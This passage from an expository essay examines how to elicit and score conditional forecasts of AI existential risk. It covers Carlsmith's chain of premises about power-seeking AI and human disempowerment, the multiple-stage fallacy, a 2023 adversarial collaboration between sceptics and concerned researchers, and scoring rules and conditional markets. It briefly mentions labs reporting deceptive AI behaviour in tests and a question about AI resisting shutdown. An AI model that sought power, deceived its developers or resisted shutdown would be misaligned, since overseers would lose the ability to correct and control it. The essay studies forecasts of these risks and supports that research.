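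Seven of the superforecasters also rated all 16 combinations of four high-scoring cruxes, two due by 2030 and two by 2050. Their average risk estimate was 10.7 times as high if all four came true and 0.3 times as high if none did. Between the main survey in July 2023 and this one in early 2024, two of them raised their unconditional forecasts about fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers say the cause may be events in the intervening months or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios. The second explanation would fit the experiments in which imagining an event made it seem more likely.

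As of December 2026, most of the questions remain open, and none of the high-scoring ones is due before 2030. The earliest question overall is due in 2026. It requires at least two of three signs that AI is taking over research and development: three review articles in reasonably prominent journals generated solely by AI, three commercial apps written solely by AI, or a survey in which more than 70% of leading mechanical engineers say they could not do their current research without AI. The first two would be hard to settle, because someone would have to show that no person contributed.

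Another question, about deceptive AI, could resolve early. It resolves as "yes" if a top lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. Labs have already described such behaviour in tests, so on a literal reading the condition may have been met, though whoever resolves the question must decide whether behaviour in a test counts.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the project's questions, including conditional ones, to the public, with a final date in 2100. McCaslin and colleagues also propose asking the original participants for new forecasts once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as they said they would.

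Having a language model write the cruxes may take less work. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a small forecasting event in 2023 where participants judged cruxes without knowing whether a person or a specially trained GPT-3.5 had written them. On average, they found the model's cruxes more informative. Current models are far more capable, but a particular sceptic would still have to choose from the model's list, since it would not show which premises they are willing to accept.

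### Following a single path

A tree keeps the branches on which an event does not happen. A chain follows one path to an outcome and multiplies the probabilities along it:

P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × P(A₃|A₁ and A₂)

The rule holds for any number of steps. But every factor after the first is a forecast conditional on all the earlier steps, so by the sixth step a sceptic has to assume five premises at once, including any she rejected earlier.

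The best-known chain in the AI debate comes from Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, who in 2021 estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to review the argument. They first worked alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and made their last forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, set their medians beside the original estimates:

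| Premise, given all the earlier ones | Original report | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
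| High-impact failures: such AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would have both the means and the motive to build AI that is hard to align. Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 42% for them and 21% for him. They were sceptical about the remaining steps, which they put at 0.5%, conditional on the first three premises, compared with 25% in Carlsmith's original report.

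The fifth premise accounts for the largest part of the disagreement, an eightfold difference. The last premise adds a factor of more than two, but Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics, since it concerns how bad it would be for AI to take control permanently. The overall estimates alone, 5% and 0.2%, would not have shown where the disagreement lies.

It is still unclear whether 5% for disempowerment is a considered view. A superforecaster might give that number because she thinks governments would shut down dangerous AI after a trillion dollars of damage. Or she might be picturing AI too weak to have caused that damage, in which case she has dropped the fourth premise without saying so.

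The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times what their medians imply. Some of this gap could come from multiplying medians. Suppose three people estimate the two steps of a chain at 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying them gives 4%, although two of the three people's own chains give 9%. The rest could arise because people see more risk when they consider the outcome as a whole.

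Another question gave a similar result. The superforecasters put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, if AGI arrives by 2070. Their chain gives about 0.3% by 2070, once powerful AI is possible. The extra 130 years and the different definitions could explain much of the difference, so measuring the effect of the chain would require a survey that uses the same end date and definitions for both estimates.

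The spreadsheet of individual answers also shows how a refusal can be recorded as a forecast. It originally listed one reviewer as giving 0.01% on several questions. When Carlsmith read the written review, he found that the correct entry for one of these questions was "No answer" and that the reviewer had given only upper limits for others, such as "Less than .5%". He corrected the public version.

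The review changed Carlsmith's estimate only a little. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the original report, he had already raised it from 5% to more than 10% within a year of publishing that report.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used a longer chain to estimate when AI will transform the economy. They define this as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, for under $25 an hour, and is already in use at scale. They entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

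| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
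| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

These multiply to 0.4%. The five technical steps alone multiply to 1.1%, so the estimate would be very low even without wars, regulation and other disruptions. AI has advanced a lot since 2023, so anyone using the chain today would need new estimates, at least for the first two steps.

The sceptical 0.4% here is a forecast of P(A), the probability of the condition in a question such as "if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, what happens to wages?" It is not a forecast of what would follow if the condition were met. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that AGI is likely eventually and would probably have an enormous effect. They also admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

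### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned of catastrophe, calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. After Trump had passed four stages, the same method gave him a 25% chance of surviving the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

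Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People use their ordinary probability for a later stage instead of its probability given that every earlier stage succeeded. They forget other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme numbers, so adding more stages can push almost any estimate towards zero. He adds that someone who wants a low answer has a motive to list more stages.

The last error compounds quickly. If each of ten steps really has a 95% chance, the outcome has a 60% chance. A cautious forecaster who says 85% at every step arrives at 20%.

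The first error can do more damage, because steps often succeed or fail for the same reason. The invented sceptic from the section on supposition thinks the technical barriers to AGI have a 10% chance of being weak and a 90% chance of being strong. Suppose that AGI requires six steps, and each succeeds 90% of the time if barriers are weak and 40% of the time if they are strong. Before she knows anything else, she gives each step a 45% chance. Multiplying the six chances together gives 0.8%.

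But each success is evidence that the barriers are weak. If she took this into account, her probabilities for the six steps would be:

45%, 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83%

Multiplied together, they give 5.7%, about seven times as much. Even if she raised each later figure halfway from 45% to its proper value, she would reach only 2.4%. She judged each step correctly on its own, but she kept picturing the world she expects, in which barriers are strong, when she was asked about a world in which five difficult things have already worked.

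This is silent substitution repeated at every link. Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see it happen. The Trump case illustrates this but can't prove it, because people tend to notice a low forecast when the event comes true. Yudkowsky concedes that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable.

Kaufman (2016) defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, after Yudkowsky had also criticised his estimate of whether doctors could one day revive frozen bodies. He points out that all his estimates were explicitly conditional and that he saw only one plausible path to revival. He also observes that businesses routinely multiply the chances that a customer will complete each stage of a purchase, and that this works better than guessing the overall chance directly. (Businesses can measure those rates, though,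 and nobody can measure how often AGI leads to disempowerment.) But Kaufman agrees that it is "really hard" to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and accepts this as a reason to trust such estimates less.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate the objection and say that they did condition each step on the earlier ones, and that this sometimes lowered the estimate. For example, they think war and strict regulation become more likely if AGI is close, because rival states and frightened workers would react. So failing to condition fully doesn't always make a chain's final probability too low.

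However, their technical steps may share a common cause. They say that expanding chip production would be easy if AGI needed little computing power and nearly impossible if it needed a vast amount. If running AGI turned out to be cheap, that would suggest it needs little, so the 46% for production should already take this into account. Raising it to 80% would increase the overall probability only to 0.7%. To reach 10%, the ten steps would have to average about 79% each, up from about 58%. Missing one such connection therefore would not overturn their conclusion, but making the same error at most of the steps could.

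Avoiding chains altogether can also mislead. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that an argument not broken into steps can hide how many conditions must hold for it to be true. In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, van Gelder (2016) recalls that people are said to make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply a series of independent chances at all. He thinks Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain this error, since people who seem to ignore the early steps may be imagining that those steps have already succeeded.

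Arguments for high risk can go wrong in the same way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many separate ways for something to happen can inflate the probability estimate. If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a 1% chance, the total is about 10%. A forecaster reluctant to go below 5% for any of them would get about 40%.

The choice of chain therefore matters as much as the numbers in it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares called Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low, partly because survival may be the outcome that needs many things to go right. If avoiding catastrophe took six steps with an 80% chance each, humanity would have only a 26% chance of avoiding it. Someone who gives each step a middling probability will find catastrophe unlikely if the chain leads to catastrophe and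 likely if it leads to survival.

### Checking a chain with the expert

An interviewer can use this sensitivity as a test. In an appendix added to his report, Carlsmith restates the argument with fewer premises and in both positive and negative forms. Good Judgment's survey asked reviewers whether the product of their answers differed greatly from their direct estimate of the overall probability, and in which direction. If an expert's figures agree across these versions, the chain probably reflects a stable view. If they don't, the interviewer should show her the results and ask which she believes, without assuming that the higher one is right.

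Before each later step, it also helps to ask the expert what she would infer from the earlier steps having happened. An interviewer might say: "AI has just done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power that nobody meant it to have. What must have been true for that to happen?" The interviewer would then ask how likely it is that humanity permanently loses control. An expert who answers "5%, because every government would now be hunting for these systems" is reasoning from the premise. If she instead says "5%, because AI can't make plans like that", she is disputing the first step again, and the interviewer needs to revisit it with her before recording the number.

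## Adversarial collaboration between sceptics and the concerned

An interviewer can find the step at which an expert stops reasoning from the premise by checking a chain of probabilities with that expert. But this won't explain why another expert, given the same premise, puts the risk a hundred times higher, so the two experts have to question each other to find out.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree jointly design the tests or questions that would distinguish between their views, and each side states in advance what would change its mind. For AI risk, people who take the conditions seriously propose them and have to work out the details with people who don't.

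### Where the method comes from

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration". In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he recalls that the idea grew out of a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would find, within minutes, a plausible way to reconcile it with her theory. He did the same when she finally designed a test of his view, and he joked that people gain 15 IQ points when they see an unwelcome result.

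His explanation is that before an experiment, people reason forwards from their theory and can't easily find the extra assumption that would save it from a bad result, so they provisionally concede that such a result would count against it. Once they know the result, they can work backwards to find that assumption, which is much easier. An expert who says "if that happened, I would put the risk at 10%" may therefore be sincere and still give a different figure when it happens. Yudkowsky suspects the opposite error, that people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. Since either error is possible, a conditional forecast is an uncertain guide to what the expert will believe later.

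Kahneman wrote rules for adversarial collaborations after a tense one with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, which Barbara Mellers arbitrated. Under these rules, the arbiter keeps the records, and both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose another experiment based on what it learned from the first.

Kahneman found his adversarial collaboration with Gary Klein, the inventor of the premortem, the most satisfying. Klein admired expert intuition and Kahneman distrusted it. Klein recalls in *Conversations With Kahneman* that they soon gave up trying to persuade each other. After about six years they had agreed on when people should trust an expert's intuition, although neither had changed his general attitude to it.

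### Eight weeks in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to AI in April and May 2023. Superforecasters and specialists had discussed threats to humanity for four months in an earlier tournament, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Critics of the tournament objected that participants had not engaged enough with each other or had not heard the best case for AI risk. The new project addressed both objections. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) presents the results, and a peer-reviewed version reporting two studies appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

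The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

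The sceptics first read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. Everyone then debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group. On these calls, each person had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. The organisers moderated about 35 calls and arranged three question sessions with specialists on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

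Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the crux was to come true and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did.

The forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 changed little:

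| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4%–55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, so they might have lowered their forecasts even without the project. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one made a change only to correct a typing error.

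Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the lack of movement. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The sceptics' list for their own side included the difficulty of killing everyone, the number of things that would have to go wrong, and the lack of real-world evidence for theoretical arguments. The concerned group's summary of the sceptics' case contained the same points, and the sceptics summarised the concerned group's case about as well. However, the organisers judged the match themselves. They did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them, and some participants said unprompted that it hadn't.

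### Would the answer bring two people closer?

Value of information measures how much a crux would change one person's forecast, but two people can both learn a lot from an event and end up disagreeing more. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated each crux's value of discrimination (VOD), the amount its answer can be expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. A negative VOD means they should expect their disagreement to grow.

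Disagreement here is a sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, the measure used for value of information. One is what the first person would gain by adopting the second person's forecast if the second person were right, and the other is the reverse. For forecasts p and q:

D(p, q) = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

VOD = D(now) − [P(c) × D(if c) + P(not c) × D(if not c)]

The crux that did best on this measure asked whether an independent evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models had certain dangerous capabilities. The organisers calculated its VOD for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Here are the forecasts of existential catastrophe for the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the organisers call Blake and Yael:

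| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| If the evaluator finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| If not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. To combine these, the organisers convert them to odds (0.18 and 0.46), multiply the odds together, take the square root and convert back, which gives 22%. The expected disagreement after the crux resolves is then

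0.22 × 1.60 + 0.78 × 0.92 = 1.07

This is 0.06 lower than the current 1.13, a reduction of about 5%. In percentage points, the gap should fall by about one, from 22.7 to 21.7.

Even that small gain depends on whose probability for the crux is right. The expected gap falls by nearly two points if Blake's 15% is right, but doesn't fall at all if Yael's 31.5% is. The second result holds because a coherent forecaster's average forecast after learning an answer has to equal her present one. Someone who expected to become less worried on balance should already be less worried. The expected convergence comes from giving some weight to Blake's doubt that the evaluator will find anything.

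For the same reason, resolving the crux would not bring the two sides to an estimate between their current ones. If the evaluator finds the capabilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart in percentage points than they are now. They will move closer only if years pass without such a finding and Yael becomes a little less concerned.

Other cruxes would probably widen the gap. The worst was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. But the concerned group thought this only 20% likely and would become more worried if it didn't happen.

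A question that both sides accept as a fair test may have little bearing on what either side believes. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, where looking for experiments on which every theory made a prediction could lead researchers to test peripheral claims. The same may have happened with AI. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem would lower the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2%, but it could not serve as a shared crux because it would not change the median sceptic's forecast.

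The evaluation crux can't resolve as "no" until the end of 2030, and it can resolve as "yes" earlier only if an evaluator reaches a formal conclusion. Nearly all the other cruxes have the same deadline. AI has probably already met one condition, solving novel mathematical problems, since AI systems have now proved famous conjectures, although the formal answer depends on the question's exact terms. The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. Both expected it to change their risk forecasts only slightly, so it is weak evidence about who is right.

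### How sceptics answered when they doubted the condition

The median sceptic gave the evaluator's finding a 1% chance, but put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1% if the finding were made, ten times the unconditional forecast of 0.1%. The sceptics gave only a 0.25% chance to two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030, but their median forecast of existential catastrophe if both happened was 1.3%. Sceptics who refused these premises would have left their forecasts at 0.1%.

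Participants forecast from both conditions twice, first in about ten minutes and later in about an hour. The wording may have differed slightly between the two rounds, and some people did not answer every question, but the medians are still worth comparing:

| Condition | Sceptics, 10 minutes | Sceptics, 1 hour | Concerned, 10 minutes | Concerned, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds dangerous capabilities | 0.25% | 1.0% | 20% | 25% |
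| AI kills increasing numbers of people | 0.32% | 1.3% | 37% | 17% |

With more time, the sceptics' median rose fourfold in both rows. Some sceptics may have stayed close to 0.1% in their quick answers because they hadn't yet worked out what the condition implied. If so, a mild answer in a short survey may partly reflect a lack of time. Alternatively, spending an hour imagining a disaster may have made catastrophe seem more likely, as it did in the experiments on imagined events. By contrast, the concerned group's answer about deaths fell below their unconditional forecast, which suggests that they had thought about how governments would respond.

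A sceptic can also accept the wording of a condition but picture a mild version of the event. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture a laboratory result that only technically counts. One sceptic, James, was explicit about this for the evaluation crux, writing that the capabilities might exist "only barely" and that a finding would probably lead people to improve their safeguards.

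James gave a real forecast for the condition as stated. If he thinks weak versions of the capabilities are much more likely than strong ones, he should give the weak versions more weight when he learns only that an evaluator has found something. But his answer doesn't tell a questioner what he would expect from the strong version. To find that out, the questioner would have to specify the strength of the capabilities in the condition.

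The organisers asked for forecasts "conditional on this question resolving positively", which doesn't distinguish between learning that the event happened and intervening to make it happen. They concluded from the written explanations that most people answered as if they had learned that the event happened.

The ambiguity was worst for a question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would mean a higher existential risk, eight said a lower one and four said it would make no difference. Both groups were split. Some took such growth as proof that people had managed to control very capable AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Agreement about growth would therefore not settle the dispute over risk.

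### Agreement on powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

The two groups gave almost the same probability to the condition that usually divides people, powerful AI by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. This is the project's most useful result for interpreting sceptics. The threshold for powerful AI was 95% of economically relevant domains, and the organisers had planned to poll a panel of economists to decide whether AI had crossed it.

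The sceptics gave a 20% chance, compared with 4% from the concerned group, that people would build such AI but not use it widely, perhaps because of its cost or a joint decision to hold back. Subtracting these figures from each group's forecast that such AI would be built leaves roughly a 70% chance of widely used powerful AI for the sceptics and 84% for the concerned. If only widely used AI could cause an existential catastrophe, their final forecasts imply a risk of about 0.2% and 24% respectively once such AI is in wide use. Doubts about deployment therefore explain very little of the gap between the groups, although these figures are rough because they combine medians from different people.

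Some of the gap comes from the strict definition of existential catastrophe, which required either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. The groups still differ widely on this question, so they disagree about more than whether a few people could survive in remote places.

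The groups came much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. The set included extinction, a halving of the population because of misuse or misaligned AI, and a fall in average wellbeing to below four out of ten:

| When a bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in that time | 70% | 60% |

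The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The last row implies that the chance of at least one bad outcome is 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Timing explains much of this near agreement, since the gap is 27 percentage points before 2100 but 10 over the whole period. The wider definition also matters, because even before 2100 the concerned group's estimate is less than five times the sceptics', compared with more than 160 times for existential catastrophe.

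Few of these sceptics thought that advanced AI was safe. Several described even a 1% risk as worryingly high. They expected slow change, partly because they thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people after AI had mastered 95% of cognitive work, and that robots would take longer to develop than AI software. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

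Those dates complicate the claim that the groups agreed about the condition. They agreed about AI that passes the 95% threshold, but disagreed about when AI would go so far beyond it that people lost control of events. A concerned participant who thinks the first will quickly lead to the second may treat them as one condition, while for a sceptic they could be centuries apart. The sceptics' low forecast does reflect what they think follows from "powerful AI" as the organisers defined it. But that definition didn't require AI to far surpass people at everything, so the forecast doesn't show what the sceptics would expect by 2100 if AI did.

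Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining dispute to differences in general attitudes to evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from what happened to other large mammals when people arrived. An expert who distrusts long arguments can accept every stipulated premise and still think extinction unlikely, because she doubts that anyone can reason reliably from those premises to that conclusion.

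### Sceptics who accept a dramatic "if"

Another group of opponents came close to the reverse result in 2025. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor of the AI Snake Oil newsletter published in the same month, predicts gradual change. At a two-day workshop that July, members of both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the others rewrote until it represented their views.

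The two camps defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that if anyone developed and deployed it within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI is very unlikely to arrive that soon, but they still answer that its consequences would be dramatic and that their own framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

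This is the clearest example of sceptics separating P(A) from P(B|A), although the definition of strong AGI partly explains why they could. AI that adapts as well as the best people will also move to new tasks as well as they do, which removes one of the main reasons to expect gradual change. The answer also depends on how strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers can't build it in a laboratory and will need slow feedback from real use. If it arrived gradually, their framework might remain helpful.

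Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to *AI 2027* is therefore mostly about whether and how the condition would be met, while the sceptics in the 2023 project mostly disagreed with their opponents about its consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor already agree that strong AGI would be disruptive, so a better argument for that would achieve nothing. Evidence that laboratories could build it quickly would matter much more to them.

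Opponents can agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI systems have already proved major mathematical conjectures and found new results in cryptography, which puts that prediction in serious doubt. Camps that look for common ground may settle on forecasts that neither has examined closely, because neither has a reason to challenge them.

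Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, discussed why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. The later joint essay found one on policy. Both camps want independent audits, more openness from AI companies and protection for whistleblowers, and both think today's AI should not control critical systems. They could agree on this without settling how likely strong AGI is.

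### Do unchanged minds mean failure?

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), 29 scholars from 13 projects described working with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

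Nobody said that the results favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Yet 27 of the 29 would do another adversarial collaboration, nine of them only under particular circumstances. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better. These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

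By that standard, the AI project's small shifts are unremarkable. Most of the scholars had been able to run an experiment together, whereas the AI forecasters must wait until 2030 for most of their evidence and until 2100 for the outcome. They talked for two months without new data, so both sides had little reason to change their forecasts.

A collaboration meant to clarify conditional judgments succeeds if it shows which condition each side accepts and where their forecasts differ, even if the two sides don't move closer together. The 2023 project did this well for the arrival of powerful AI but less well for what follows, since no crux that would resolve by 2030 explained more than a small part of the dispute. A combination of cruxes might explain more, but the organisers didn't ask for forecasts conditional on several coming true together.

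Kahneman's experience is a reason to be cautious about the explanations people gave. He publicly withdrew a chapter of his best-known book after other researchers failed to replicate many of the studies behind it, and then noticed that none of his important opinions had changed. He concluded that people believe their reasons because they already believe the conclusion. If that is true of AI forecasters, a sceptic's written argument about slow deployment is weaker evidence of how she arrived at her forecast than it appears.

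Group loyalty may partly explain the disagreement. Among the cruxes that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the most informative for the concerned group was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation for this pattern is that people expect colleagues they trust to change their minds only for good reasons. Researchers could test this by showing participants the same new argument and randomly attributing it to a superforecaster or an alignment researcher. If the attribution affects participants' views much more than the argument does, more debate between the groups will have little effect.

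Kahneman and Klein both had allies who objected to their working together. Few experts will want to explain to colleagues why they spent two months helping an opponent write better questions, particularly if they think the questions are propaganda.

The choice of participants therefore limits what the project can show about AI sceptics in general. The organisers wanted sceptics who reasoned well and cooperated, and everyone they chose was willing to spend weeks discussing extinction. Critics such as Bender, who object to the question itself, were not represented. Judging by the 90% median, people who think powerful AI is impossible were not represented either. A group of economists or machine-learning researchers who doubt that AI will go much further might have disagreed with the concerned group about how likely the condition was, as well as about its consequences.

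The time required is another limit. If the median hours were typical, the 22 participants spent about 1,200 hours on the project in total, not counting the organisers' time. That is too much for a routine survey, but a smaller version could pair one sceptic with one concerned expert for a few calls. They would write a condition together, forecast from it separately, and then say which details each had assumed.

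When an expert won't take part, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting someone loosely connected to them who shares the expert's theory but has less reputation at stake. For example, a former student of a leading AI critic might be willing to negotiate the wording of a condition that the critic refuses to discuss. The forecast would be the student's own, but researchers could then ask the critic which parts of it are wrong.

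## Scoring conditional forecasts, and conditions that came true

Experts who spend weeks negotiating a condition with an opponent have to think about what it implies. Most forecasters work alone, and organisers use scores and prizes to get them to think carefully. These incentives nearly vanish when a forecaster thinks the condition is almost impossible, because organisers can score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true.

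### What a careless answer costs

The usual score for a probability forecast is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an expert believes that the outcome has probability q but reports r, her expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

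The last term comes from her own uncertainty, and no answer can reduce it. The first term is her penalty for misreporting. It is zero only when r equals q, so she does best by reporting honestly.

If the question is conditional and A doesn't happen, the organisers void it and she loses nothing. Her expected cost for misreporting is then

P(A) × (r − q)²

Suppose a sceptic gives A a 1% chance, as the median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did for the evaluator's finding. With careful thought she would put the outcome at 30% given A, but she writes 10%. The 20-point error raises her expected loss by 0.01 × 0.2², or 0.0004. If the organisers pay $1,000 minus $1,000 times her loss, the error lowers her expected payment by 40 cents. At the $100 an hour that economists earned in the survey of AI scenarios, 40 cents pays for about 14 seconds of thought. For someone who gives A a 50%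 chance, the same error lowers the expected payment by $20, which pays for 12 minutes.

A question about the probability of A and B together always resolves, but it penalises the sceptic's errors even less. A 20-point error in P(B|A) becomes a 0.2-point error in the joint probability, and the expected loss falls to 0.000004. Raising the stakes on the conditional question could help, but they would have to reach $50,000 before the same error cost her an expected $20. If the organisers set the stake according to the P(A) she reports, she also has a reason to misreport P(A).

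Many experts will answer carefully for the sake of their reputation or because the question interests them. But an organiser can't assume that a scoring rule has made a sceptic think as hard about the condition as a believer did.

### Markets that refund trades

A conditional prediction market sells shares that pay $1 if B happens, and refunds every trade if A doesn't happen. The price is an estimate of P(B|A). IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a more elaborate version called SciCast, a combinatorial market in which traders could bet on one event given another. SciCast produced public forecasts for hundreds of events in science and technology.

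The refund returns a sceptic's money if A doesn't happen, but gives her little reason to trade. If she thinks a share priced at 10 cents is worth 30 cents, she expects to gain 20 cents if A happens. If she gives A a 1% chance, her average gain is 0.2 cents, and her money may be tied up for years. Sceptics will mostly stay out, so the price will reflect the views of people who find A plausible.

Even a well-informed price need not show what A would cause. Suppose two markets ask about the risk of an AI disaster, one if the government pauses AI development and the other if it doesn't. The government is more likely to order a pause when it sees evidence of danger:

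| Evidence | Chance of this evidence | Chance of a pause | Disaster with a pause | Disaster without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 20% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Reassuring | 80% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

A pause reduces the risk in both rows. Yet shares in a disaster should trade at about 15 cents in the market that assumes a pause and 5 cents in the one that assumes none, because about 71% of the futures with a pause have alarming evidence, compared with 12% of those without one. A politician who took the price difference to be the effect of a pause would wrongly conclude that pausing triples the risk.

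These prices correctly answer the learning question of what to expect on hearing that the government has ordered a pause. To measure the effect of a pause, a government would have to decide whether to order one by a method unrelated to the danger, such as a lottery. Governments could do that for a few small policies, but nobody can decide by lottery whether AGI arrives.

### Rewards that don't depend on the condition

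Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes randomly assigning highly accurate forecasters to separate teams and asking each team to predict the other's median forecast. The organisers can score these predictions within days, even when the question is about 2100. For a conditional question, the factor P(A) disappears, because the organisers can score predictions against the other team's median whether or not A happens. A 20-point error would cost $40 on the scale above.

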